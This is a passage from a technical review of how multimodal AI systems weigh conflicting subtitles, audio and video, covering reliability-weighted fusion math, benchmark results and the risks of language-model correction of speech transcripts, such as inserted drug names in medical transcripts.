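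Giving models a way to report a contradiction isn't enough to make them do so reliably. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes questions that contain a false detail about a video's picture or sound, with "The audio detail in the question is incorrect" among the possible answers. The researchers tried six variations, some of which warned that the question might be false or asked directly whether it was accurate, but none solved the problem.

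A model's internal activity may contain information about a conflict that its answers don't reflect. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2-Audio's internal activity, and it distinguished true descriptions of the sound from false ones with up to 98% accuracy. However, the false descriptions may have contained more negations, so the classifier could have relied on their wording rather than on a conflict with the sound. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) reports a similar gap for unclear recordings. When asked whether their own transcription would be reliable, models usually predicted that it would be. A small program that used the output of the model's audio encoder predicted failures much better than the models did, before they had generated a word.

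Piao and colleagues made Gemma 4 report conflicts more often by changing how it chose each word. They ran the model once with all the inputs and once with only the sound and the question, then combined the scores for each possible next word:

new score = 1.5 × score from sound − 0.5 × score from all inputs

This penalises words that the picture and text make more likely. When all the evidence was in words, the share of answers that acknowledged the conflict rose from 7.2% to 38.6%, while answers based on the picture fell from 74.9% to 38.8%. The model didn't follow the sound more often as a result, and some of its answers shifted to the typed text.

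### A video with faulty subtitles

None of these benchmarks uses a video whose subtitles contain ordinary recognition errors, but they give some indication of what would happen. Suppose the speaker mentions two dogs, the subtitles have "ten dogs", and the picture shows two. A recent model will probably rely on the picture if asked how many dogs are visible. If asked how many dogs the speaker mentioned, or to summarise the video, it may repeat the error.

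The risk is greater for a price, a name or a dose that the picture doesn't show, because the model then has only the soundtrack and the subtitles to choose between. All ten models tested by Yan and colleagues preferred text to sound when the two conflicted, although the sounds were not spoken versions of the text. Billa used actual speech, and the better models followed it most of the time, but they had instructions to do so, which a person uploading a video with subtitles is unlikely to add.

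Subtitles that are part of the picture could affect models differently from a separate text file. In Tri-PvP, when the sound was also a spoken statement, Gemma 4 followed a sentence shown as an image about 75% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so about 13% of the time. Those images contained only text on a white background, so the result may not apply to subtitles in a film.

Real subtitles also differ from most of the false text in these experiments because the lines around an error are nearly all correct. A model could reasonably come to rely on them during a video, which would make a single wrong number harder to detect. The wrong word will usually sound like the right one, unlike "sun shines" and "crust is". Recognisers also make more mistakes where the sound is unclear, so a model that checks the soundtrack may get the same word wrong. A realistic test would use a recogniser's actual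 errors, keep the noise that caused them, and compare the model's answers with and without the subtitles.

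## Weighting unreliable inputs against reliable ones

A model that receives both subtitles and a soundtrack needs a rule for how much weight to give each when they disagree. Statistics provides one rule for measurements, such as a length or a position, and another for choices between words. Both rules require an estimate of each source's reliability, which has proved harder to obtain than the rules themselves.

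### Averaging measurements

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity and give the values *x*₁ and *x*₂. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, and their variances (the average squared errors) are σ₁² and σ₂². The weighted average *w**x*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂ is then correct on average for any weight *w*, and its variance is

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which means that *w*σ₁² = (1 − *w*)σ₂². Solving for *w* gives

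*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each measurement therefore counts in proportion to 1/σ², and the same holds for more than two. The variance of the combined estimate is

1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

which is always smaller than that of the best single measurement. If the errors also follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), this average is the value that makes the observed measurements most probable. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined variance is 0.8. Even the poor instrument helps a little, provided its variance is known.

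Ernst and Banks (2002) found that people combine sight and touch in nearly this way. Their participants judged the height of a ridge that they saw on a stereoscopic display and felt through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. The researchers first measured the smallest height difference people could detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the height by touch, 4% by sight with a clear picture, and 20% by sight with the noisiest picture. From these figures, the rule predicts a weight for vision of about 0.82 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest.

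When Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by 3 or 6 mm, people's judgements shifted about as much as predicted. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have set the weights during the one second they saw and felt each ridge.

Some AI models also adjust how much weight they give each input, though less accurately. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports a September 2026 test that gave models a picture of a marker on a ruler and a verbal cue to the same position. Given how precisely each model used either cue alone, the picture should have had a weight between 0.15 and 0.54, depending on the model. The actual weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler also fell furthest below their ideal weights. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) found in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination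 in LLMs* that capable models often shift their weights in the right direction, but that accurate models are not necessarily robust.

Averaging fails for words, including most spoken numbers. Suppose a transcript contains "50" with a weight of 0.8, and an on-screen note contains "15" with a weight of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 43, which appears in neither source. A small error in measuring the ridge gives a height close to the true one, but a recogniser that mishears "fifteen" usually outputs "fifty". The correct number is therefore probably either 15 or 50, and almost certainly not a number between them.

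### Whether two signals have the same cause

Both kinds of combination assume that the sources concern the same thing. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Körding, Beierholm and colleagues tested how people deal with signals that may be unrelated. Nineteen people saw a flash and heard a tone at the same moment, then reported the position of each. The flash and the tone could each come from any of five positions from left to right. The standard deviation of people's errors was about 2° for sight and 9° for hearing. If they always merged the two signals by inverse-variance weighting, they would place the tone about 95% of the way towards the flash, however far apart the two were.

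The flash had less influence on the perceived position of the tone when the two were further apart. A model that always merged the signals explained 56% of the variance in people's responses, compared with 97% for a model that also estimated whether the signals had a common cause.

Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, give the general formula. If *p* is the probability of a common cause before the signals *x*₁ and *x*₂ arrive, the probability afterwards is

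P(common | *x*₁, *x*₂) = *p* P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | common) / [*p* P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | common) + (1 − *p*) P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | separate)]

The final estimate is an average of the merged and separate estimates, weighted by the probability that the two signals have a common cause. Very different signals are unlikely to have a common cause, so the influence of one on the other gradually declines as the difference between them grows. The same model accounts for an illusion in which people who hear more beeps than there are flashes often see extra flashes.

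Suppose someone talks while showing a photograph of two dogs, and the transcript contains "ten dogs". If the speaker is describing the photograph, "ten" must be a mistake, which might happen 1% of the time. If the speaker is talking about other dogs, "ten" might come up 5% of the time. If the speaker was initially 90% likely to be describing the photograph, the formula compares 0.9 × 0.01 with 0.1 × 0.05 and lowers that probability to 64%, so the speaker probably said "two". If the initial probability was 50%, it falls to 17%, and the system should keep "ten".

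This example uses invented numbers to show how a reliable picture can introduce errors into a correct transcript. The fusion systems described below skip this step and treat all their inputs as being about the same thing.

### Multiplying probabilities

For a choice between words, the system needs the probability that each source gives to each candidate. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand and the sources make independent errors, the combined probability of a word *y* is proportional to the product of the separate probabilities. A reliability weight *r* can be added as an exponent:

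P(*y*) ∝ P₁(*y*)^*r*₁ × P₂(*y*)^*r*₂ × …

A source with a weight of 1 counts in full, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect because all its factors become 1. Weights in between make the source's probabilities more even without changing which word has the highest probability in that source.

Suppose the recogniser scores "fifty" slightly higher than "fifteen", while a second source, such as a blurred invoice on the screen, points clearly to "fifteen". Both sources have a weight of 1.

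| | "Fifty" | "Fifteen" |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second source | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Product, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Multiplying the probabilities makes "fifteen" the more likely word, at 0.86. If the second source's weight is only 0.5, its probabilities become √0.1 and √0.9, or about 0.32 and 0.95. "Fifteen" is still more likely, but its probability drops to 0.67.

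Suppose the system receives the transcript "fifty" and treats it as 99% certain. The products are 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so "fifty" has a normalized probability of 0.92. The second source is as clear as before, but the transcript's false certainty outweighs it. To reverse the result, the system would have to reduce the transcript's weight below about 0.48.

An ordinary cascade is worse because it passes on only the text, which amounts to giving "fifty" a probability of 1 and "fifteen" a probability of 0. Zero stays zero when it is multiplied by anything or raised to a smaller positive power. A system can use other evidence to correct the transcript only if it leaves some probability for the alternatives.

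Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each source adds its own evidence for or against a word. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses this sum as a baseline for how models should combine pictures with text. In the baseline, each input shifts the answer as much when the two are combined as it does alone. The paper then allows for systematic deviations from this baseline.

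The assumption of independent errors often fails for speech. Suppose two recognisers each give "fifty" a probability of 0.8. Combining them as if their errors were independent gives 0.94, but if the same slammed door affected both, the probability should stay at 0.8 because the second transcript adds no information. The same problem can arise when a model combines a recording with its transcript, since noise in the recording can affect both.

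A system can also count prior knowledge twice. A recogniser's probabilities already reflect how common each word is. If the second source's probabilities do too, the system has to divide the product of the two by the word's prior probability.

### Estimating reliability

The simplest way to estimate a source's reliability is to see how decisive it is. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, is high when a source spreads its probability evenly and zero when it is certain. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, turn it into a weight:

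*r* = 1 − *H* / log *C*

where *C* is the number of options. In the example above, the undecided recogniser gets a weight of only 0.03 and the second source gets 0.53, so "fifteen" wins at 0.76. But a transcript that is 99% certain of "fifty" gets a weight of 0.92, and "fifty" then wins at 0.96. Without the entropy weights, it won at 0.92. Entropy weighting therefore makes a confident error slightly harder to correct.

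Recognisers often make such errors when the sound is unclear. *RAS* (2026) proposes training recognisers to write a placeholder where they cannot make out a word, and measuring their reliability with a score that accounts for these placeholders. A later model could then at least use the placeholders to locate the words for which it needs other evidence.

Developers can measure a recogniser's consistent overconfidence on recordings with known transcripts. Suppose words it rates as 99% certain are correct only 80% of the time. Replacing 0.99 with 0.8 in the example makes "fifteen" the top candidate again, at 0.69. However, a correction based on average performance will still overstate the recogniser's accuracy in an unusually noisy room.

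In a second method, the network predicts a variance for each input along with its estimate. The network represents each input internally as a list of numbers, and the system can average these lists, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. A final layer then turns the average into an answer, so combining "fifty" and "fifteen" doesn't have to give a number between them.

A third method is a learned gate, a small network that outputs a weight for each input and learns from the accuracy of the final answer. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses one to combine a speaker's voice with a transcript that may contain errors. Weights can also change within a sentence, as in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025), which predicts how reliable the sound and lip movements are from one stretch to the next.

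Predicted variances and learned gates are also vulnerable to confident errors. When the speech recognizer outputs a wrong but plausible number, a network that receives only the transcript has no evidence in its input for giving that number less weight.

### Weights that help

Holk and colleagues looked for wrong instructions in robot training data, such as "Place bottle in box" attached to a recording of a robot picking up a bottle. Such an instruction resembles a misheard command because it is plausible and only the other evidence reveals the error. Their program uses video from the robot's head and wrist cameras and the positions of its joints. For each of these three inputs, it estimates task probabilities by comparing the recording with similar ones, then multiplies the probabilities using entropy weights. If the result differs from the written instruction, the program flags the recording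 and suggests another instruction.

The researchers tested this on 2,980 recordings of a real robot handling bottles and mugs, after pairing 30% of the recordings with wrong instructions. In 10% of the recordings, the operator had also neglected the head camera, so part of the scene was out of view. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of wrong instructions found with the share of flagged instructions that were wrong.

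| Evidence used | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint positions only | 90.4 |
| Cameras only | 90.7 |
| Everything, equal weights | 89.4 |
| Everything, entropy weights | 91.8 |

With equal weights, using all the evidence was slightly worse than using either part alone. Entropy weights made it slightly better, mainly because the program found more of the errors. When the program correctly flagged an instruction, its suggested replacement was right 97.9% of the time.

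The method suits this problem because a camera that misses the object usually produces an uncertain estimate, which has high entropy. The method also requires a fixed list of tasks, so a robot with ten possible commands could use it to check a transcript, but it would be difficult to apply to open-ended dictation.

### Weights that did not follow the damage

*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) weights each input using both a predicted variance and a learned gate. The network represents each input as a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², raises it to a power *r* given by the gate, and multiplies the results together. Raising a Gaussian to the power *r* multiplies its 1/σ² by *r*, so the mean of the product is an average of the inputs' means, weighted by *r*/σ².

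One version of the network detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory results. After training the network, the researchers damaged one input at a time and recorded that input's weight *r*. The training data had included no damage of this kind.

| Damaged input | Undamaged | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
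| ECG | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| X-ray | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Only the weight of the laboratory results fell steadily. The ECG's weight fell at first, but rose above its original level under severe damage. The network also predicted a lower variance for the badly damaged ECG, so *r*/σ² nearly doubled. The network therefore assigned the ECG the most confidence when the signal was least informative. A speech recogniser fails in a similar way when it produces a fluent sentence from noise.

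The damage had little effect on accuracy in most cases. Palo and colleagues measured the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with an enlarged heart above one without. This probability was 0.758 with undamaged inputs and 0.745 with the severely damaged ECG. It was 0.769 when random numbers replaced the laboratory results, so the network did not need the only input whose weight responded correctly.

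A second version predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 48 hours, and its inputs include clinical text. When the researchers erased about half the numbers that represent the text and added noise, the text's weight rose slightly, from 0.888 to 0.892.

The weights are unreliable because training rewarded correct predictions without identifying which inputs were damaged. Training also cannot separate *r* from the variance, because only *r*/σ² affects the result. A weight of 0.8 with a variance of 2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.4 with a variance of 1. Palo and colleagues therefore warn against reading *r* as a measure of quality.

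The weights still helped when inputs were missing altogether, raising the average ranking score from 0.810 to 0.825 in a controlled comparison on the mortality data. A missing input is easier to handle than an unreliable one because the system can detect that it is missing.

### Training on known amounts of noise

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, found similar failures in systems that recognise emotions from a speaker's face and voice. When they added noise to the picture, mild noise hardly changed the weights based on predicted variance, and the picture kept considerable weight even when the noise was extreme. Adjusting the weights for each example could give worse results than keeping them fixed.

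Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to how such networks learn. Emotion is easier to learn from the voice in these recordings, so the network comes to rely on the voice and underuses the picture. If the picture then seems uncertain, the system reduces the picture's influence again.

During training, the proposed system adds a known amount of noise to each input, and a small network learns to predict that amount. The system also measures how much its answer changes when it leaves out the voice or the picture, and gives more weight to whichever it has been underusing. The table shows the percentage of emotions recognised correctly when half of the examples contain noise.

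| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple combination of separate predictions | 58.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| Best earlier method with adjustable weights | 68.6 | 60.3 | 56.1 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 70.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 |

With moderate noise, the new method lost 2.5 percentage points, while the best earlier one lost 8.2. The new method did about as well with a kind of noise that was not in its training data. The noise predictor explains only part of the improvement, since the system still scored 64.6% with moderate noise without the predictor.

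Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, use a similar noise predictor. For two inputs, their weights follow the inverse-variance rule, with the predicted noise in place of σ. On the same collection of emotional speech, their system was 73.9% accurate with complete inputs and 67.8% when they masked half of the sound and half of the picture. The best competing system scored 67.9% and 62.7%.

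Meng and Wei's system is more accurate than its competitor on both intact and damaged inputs, but damage reduced its accuracy more. It lost 6.1 points and the competitor lost 5.2. On videos of everyday actions, it lost 6.0 and the competitor lost 2.4. Its advantage on damaged inputs therefore comes from its higher starting accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that the quality estimates reduced the loss.

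Masked or noisy inputs are also a poor model of transcription errors. A network can learn to recognise the traces that noise leaves throughout a picture or a recording, but changing "fifteen" to "fifty" leaves no such trace in the text. For speech, a noise predictor would have to examine the recording and reduce the transcript's weight wherever the sound is unclear. This would help with errors caused by background noise, but not with a name that the recogniser gets wrong in a quiet room.

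### Finding changes of topic

Adding sound can make a system less sensitive to transcription errors even without reliability weights. In *Reading Between the Waves*, Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find topic changes in YouTube videos. For each sentence, the model receives one vector for the text and another for the sound in a two-second window on either side of the break before it. The model joins the two vectors end to end, and more elaborate ways of combining them brought no consistent improvement.

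With the original transcripts, the model had an F1 of 53.0, compared with 48.8 for a larger text-only model. The researchers then replaced the transcripts with the output of six speech recognisers. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost with three of them.

| Recogniser | WER (%) | Loss, text only | Loss, text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Whisper tiny | 24.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
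| Vosk-small | 38.1 | 12.8 | 5.8 |

At a WER of 38%, adding sound cut the loss from 12.8 to 5.8 points. The text-only model had an F1 of about 36, and a version that used only sound had 35 in a separate test. Using both raised the F1 to about 47, well above either source alone.

This works because a change of topic is often audible. When Freisinger and colleagues examined the videos in which sound helped most, they found pauses, drops in pitch, changes of speaker and short pieces of music at the breaks between topics. These cues remain even if the recogniser gets every word wrong, so they are largely independent of the transcript's errors. But they can't recover misheard words or show whether a speaker said "fifty" or "fifteen".

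The comparison also has a weakness, because the two models use different networks to process text, and the larger network may happen to be more sensitive to errors. Testing the combined model's text network without the sound would show how much of the difference this explains.

### Measuring a transcript's influence on gestures

Before a system can reduce a transcript's influence, it has to know how large that influence is. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantics Matter*, measure it in a system that generates gestures for virtual characters. The system divides a movement into short segments and describes each as one of a fixed set of patterns. During training, it predicts the next pattern twice, once from the sound, the text and the speaker's identity, and once without the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two predictions differ:

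*D* = Σ P(pattern | with text) × log [P(pattern | with text) / P(pattern | without text)]

If the text doesn't change the probabilities, *D* is zero. Suppose there are only two patterns, holding up fingers and a simple beat of the hand. The system gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 without the text, and 0.8 and 0.2 with it. *D* is then 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms.

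Another part of the system estimates whether each segment calls for a meaningful gesture. When a segment does, training pushes *D* above 0.6 so that the text substantially affects the movement. For other segments, training keeps *D* low so that the movement follows the rhythm of the voice.

Xing and colleagues point out that a large *D* shows that the text changed the gesture, but not that the text was correct. If a recogniser transcribed "nine years" as "five years", *D* could be just as large as with a correct transcript.

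The training may even make such errors more harmful, because it makes the system rely more on the text. Hiding the transcript lowered the score for producing the right meaningful gestures from 0.260 to 0.227, but only from 0.251 to 0.232 in a version trained without the control on *D*.

The system estimates background noise from the quietest moments of the recording and adjusts its internal processing to it. When noise was as loud as the speech, the score for meaningful gestures was 0.224, compared with 0.194 for a version without the components that handle noise. But these components respond only to the background sound and don't check the transcript. Xing and colleagues tested noisy audio and hidden text, but they report no test with wrong words.

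The finished system also omits the prediction made without text, which it needs only for training. A version that kept this prediction could look for words that greatly change the gesture in noisy parts of the recording, since those are the words most worth checking before the character moves.

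## Repairing the transcript with language models, video and the user

Once a system has identified a doubtful word, it can try to correct it by searching the recogniser's other guesses, using video of the speaker or the scene, or asking the speaker.

### Correction from a list of candidates

In generative error correction, a language model receives the whole hypothesis list, instead of only the first transcript, and writes a new one. *HyPoradise* (2023), a widely used collection of such lists, describes how to make them. A recogniser runs beam search, and a program removes duplicates and keeps the five most probable transcripts, *h*₁ to *h*₅. The language model then looks for the sentence *y* with the highest

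P(*y* | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅)

Developers can simply prompt an existing model to do this, or train one on lists paired with correct transcripts.

The list shows which words are uncertain. If the five candidates differ only in that some have "two dogs" and others "ten dogs", only the number is in doubt. The right word may appear in a lower-ranked candidate, and several wrong words can together suggest how the right one sounded. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in West Frisian, which about 400,000 people in the Netherlands speak. The speaker said "der wiene mar" ("there were only"). The candidates began "de wine mat", "de wine moat", "de wiene mat", "de wiene moat" and "de wine hat". GPT-5.1 wrote "der wiene mar", although neither "der" nor "mar" was in any candidate.

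A list of candidate transcripts can help more when it contains correct words that the first candidate lacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 25.8% on noisy clips of people talking. Always choosing the best of its five candidates would have lowered this to 16.7%, and combining the right words from all five would have lowered it to 13.7%. A small language model trained for the task lowered it only to 24.6%. The right words were often in the list, but the model did not pick them out. A very confident recogniser may produce five nearly identical candidates, in which case the other four add little to the first.

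### Testing on sentences the model had not seen

If a language model read the test sentences during its training, it may be recalling them instead of correcting errors. This is a particular concern for small languages, where researchers reuse the same few public texts. Hao and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.1 on a public collection and on 203 unpublished sentences. They took 103 from a storybook with no online version, and a native speaker wrote the other 100 for the study.

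| Transcript | WER, public text (%) | WER, unpublished text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's first candidate | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Best of the five candidates | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| New transcript by GPT-5.1 | 8.9 | 13.8 |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors in both the public and unpublished tests, so memorised text is unlikely to explain the improvement. The unpublished test was small, with four male speakers in a quiet laboratory. The improvement also depended heavily on the choice of language model. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the team trained on Frisian lists, left 97% of the public sentences unchanged.

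GPT-5.1 performed much worse when it had to choose one of the five candidates, with a WER of 12.1% on the public text. Most of its advantage came from writing words that the recogniser had not proposed, which is also the main risk. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of repair methods, rates the robustness of correction as low to medium, compared with medium to high for methods that only re-rank the candidates.

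### When correction does harm

In the public Frisian sentences, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 of the recogniser's 3,866 errors but introduced 422 new ones. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many errors there were to begin with. Let *e* be the recogniser's error rate, *r* the share of errors that the language model fixes, and *d* the share of correct words that it spoils. The error rate after correction is roughly

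*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

which is lower than *e* only if

*e* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The Frisian counts imply that *r* was about 45% and *d* about 1.7%, so correction would do net harm below a WER of about 3.6%. The real threshold is probably higher, because a good recogniser's few remaining errors tend to be harder to fix.

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) shows such a threshold, using 191 simulated medical consultations from Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected transcripts from four recognisers, one of which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. It worked from a single transcript, without a list of alternatives. The table shows WER before and after correction.

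| Recogniser | Nigeria (%) | United Kingdom (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 27.4 → 23.9 | 18.4 → 12.2 | 14.2 → 8.5 |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 24.1 → 21.0 | 20.7 → 15.3 | 14.9 → 9.8 |
| Soniox | 17.5 → 16.3 | 12.0 → 11.7 | 8.1 → 8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2 → 12.9 | 9.3 → 10.4 | 6.2 → 9.8 |

Correction helped in every case where WER was at least 12% and hurt in every case where it was 10.2% or lower. The threshold is specific to this language model and these instructions. Gemini correcting its own transcripts is a special case, since the correction adds no new knowledge.

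Correcting a transcript with a language model can reduce errors on average while making one dangerous kind more common. When Gemini corrected Canary-1B's transcripts of the Nigerian consultations, the number of medications replaced by another term fell by 44, but the number of inserted medications, which had no counterpart in the correct transcript, rose by 12. Inserted terms for substance abuse rose by 10. An invented drug name that is spelled correctly is harder for a reader to notice than a misspelt one. Gemini was best at fixing small spelling differences. Most wrong medical terms differed from the right one by fewer than five characters, and Gemini fixed about two-thirds of these.

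Correcting a transcript to make it easier to read can also change its meaning. Medical lecturers in South Korea mix English terms into Korean sentences, and recognisers often spell these terms in Korean letters. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AI_LectureNote*, tested a program in which a language model restores the English spelling and tidies the wording. The average share of English terms in Latin letters rose from 39% to 71% with Whisper's transcripts, and from 26% to 65% with those of a newer recogniser, gpt-4o-transcribe.

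One of the researchers then compared the results with 282 correct sentences. The meaning had changed in 34 sentences from the Whisper version and 36 from the other. Some of these errors, such as "lipocyte" for "lymphocyte", came from the recogniser. The language model introduced others. It changed "hypercalcemia", too much calcium in the blood, to "hypercalciuria", too much in the urine, and it added ibuprofen to a passage that had not mentioned it.

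Lee and colleagues also checked 101 statements that depended on a direction, such as "hypo-" or "hyper-". After correction, the number of wrong or missing directions rose from 7 to 11 with Whisper and from 11 to 13 with gpt-4o-transcribe. Nine of the failures were the same in both corrected versions, and several of those statements had been right in every uncorrected transcript, so the language model must have reversed them. The model also fixed some serious errors, such as "Annihilation" for "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax. The direction counts come from only four lectures and one annotator, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish how common it is.

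Checking a note's quotations against the corrected transcript would not reveal changes made during correction, but keeping the original transcript and marking every correction would at least let a reader compare the two versions.

### Reading lips

Lip movements provide evidence that background noise cannot damage. The system in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, called DualHyp, combines them with sound in four steps:

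1. Whisper produces five candidate transcripts from the sound.
2. A lip-reading model, BRAVEn, produces five more from the silent video.
3. Two small networks label each 0.4 seconds of sound and video, roughly the length of a word, as clean, noisy or mixed.
4. A language model receives the ten candidates and both rows of labels, and writes the final transcript.

The researchers trained the language model and the labelling networks on artificially damaged clips. In the main test, they added speech, music and other noise at −10 to 10 dB and covered half of the video segments with an object.

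| Method | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Lip reading alone | 39.7 |
| Whisper alone | 25.8 |
| Language model with Whisper's list | 24.6 |
| Language model with Whisper's list and video features | 24.7 |
| Vote among both lists, without a language model | 22.0 |
| Language model with both lists | 14.2 |
| Language model with both lists and quality labels | 13.2 |

The final WER of 13.2% is 48.8% lower than Whisper's. Most of the improvement came from the second list, and the quality labels contributed one percentage point. The lip reader made many more errors than Whisper, but different ones. The best possible combination of words from all ten candidates would have had a WER of 4.5%.

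LipGER, the version with video features, also had access to the lips but gained nothing from them. It feeds numerical features of the video into the language model through an added component called an adapter. According to the paper, the adapter doesn't bridge the gap between video features and the text the model was built to process. A lip reader's written guesses are already text, so they need no such conversion. LipGER also has only Whisper's list of candidates, so the lips can't contribute a complete alternative sentence. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers trained LipGER only on clips at 0 dB or better after finding that noisier clips made its training unstable.

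Combining sound and video earlier, inside a single recogniser, worked well only in noise the recogniser had been trained on. For one such recogniser, Auto-AVSR, that included the babble of many voices. In this babble, the error rate was 18.9% when a language model corrected Auto-AVSR's output and 20.4% with DualHyp. When the noise was other people's speech, the error rate was 39.0% with corrected Auto-AVSR and 16.0% with DualHyp.

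In one example, the speaker said "project management is really my specialist area". Whisper's candidates included "thank you" and "god bless you", while the lip reader's included "specialist theory" and "special considering". The language model discarded Whisper's candidates and wrote the correct sentence, including "area", which was in none of the candidates. Such guesses can also fail, as when the model changed "end of november" to "november and december". It also changed "the best bat hotel in town" to "the best bistro in town", although six of the ten candidates contained "hotel".

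The lip reader's guesses for "bat" included "pat", "bad" and "band". These words look alike because "b" and "p" use the same lip movement, and the tongue makes the final sounds inside the mouth. "Fifteen" and "fifty" probably look almost as similar, so lip reading may not help much with the numbers that recognisers confuse most easily.

DualHyp also requires a good lip reader for the language. In a test with babble as loud as the speech, it improved on Whisper in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese but not in French. It did worse than Whisper in all four of the additional languages reported in an appendix. In German, WER rose from 55.7% to 100.4%. The German lip reader's own WER was 96.6%, so its candidates were nearly useless, but the language model evidently used them anyway. Averaged over the eight languages, DualHyp raised WER from about 57% to 67%.

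### Using the scene instead of the lips

On television, the speaker is often off screen or too far away for lip reading. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a recogniser that uses lip movements on clips from television series, its WER was 78.3%. Their paper, *Speech Recognition on TV Series with Video-Guided Post-ASR Correction*, instead uses the video as context for correcting the transcript. A video model names the series and describes the scene. GPT-4o then receives this information along with the transcript and is told to correct only obvious errors.

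This lowered the word error rate (WER) of transcripts from the recogniser WavLM from 29.8% to 23.6%, while GPT-4o without the video lowered it only to 29.5%. WER fell less for the best of the four recognisers tested, from 22.7% to 21.0%. In one clip, the system corrected WavLM's "a be hi hat" to "a beehive".

Recognising the series may matter as much as seeing the scene. On 100 clips transcribed with WavLM, the WER was 23.4% with questions only about the series and its background, 23.7% with questions only about the scene, and 22.5% with both. A model that identifies a clip as coming from *Friends* can correct "Tribbyany" to "Tribbiani". It may also have memorised the dialogue, since scripts of popular series are easy to find online. The method may therefore work less well on a home video or a company meeting. Yang and colleagues don't test it on unpublished programmes, whereas Hao and colleagues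 tested unpublished Frisian sentences.

A still picture can help in the same way, but it can also distract. *VHASR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares systems that recognise spoken descriptions of photographs. Adding the photograph raised the WER of one earlier system from 3.8% to 4.3% and of another from 13.6% to 13.8%. The researchers blame irrelevant parts of the pictures, such as the background. Their own system divides the photograph into patches and gives less weight to those that don't match the sound. It writes one transcript with the picture and one without, and where they differ, it keeps the word that better matches the picture. Without extra training data, its WER was 3.6%, compared with 3.9% for their recogniser without pictures.

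In one example, the system correctly changed "room" to "river" in "a man fly fishes in a large room". In another, it changed "there is a glass" to "there is a gas", which matches the correct transcript. The speaker probably meant a gas stove, because the next sentence describes a bowl on it. A reader who judged the repair by how natural the sentence sounds would have marked it wrong.

Choosing words that match the picture can also introduce errors when the speaker is talking about something else.

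### Training the next model on simulated errors

Developers can also leave errors in the transcript and train the model that receives it to cope with them. This normally requires many recordings with both a recogniser's transcript and the desired output, which are scarce in medicine because of privacy. *MEDSAGE* (Binici, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to imitate a recogniser's mistakes in written dialogues.

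They first compare a small set of real transcripts with the correct text, and measure the recogniser's WER and its proportions of substitutions, deletions and insertions. A program then goes through a clean dialogue and marks words at random. The probability of a given type of error at any word is

P(error) × P(type | error)

where P(error) is the WER. If the WER is 40% and three-quarters of the errors are substitutions, the program marks 30% of words for substitution. It simply removes the words chosen for deletion. The language model sees a few real examples, such as "took a Tylenol" transcribed as "shook tie-and-all", and replaces each marked word with something that sounds similar. Where the program asks for an insertion, the model adds an ordinary word, but not a drug or a symptom.

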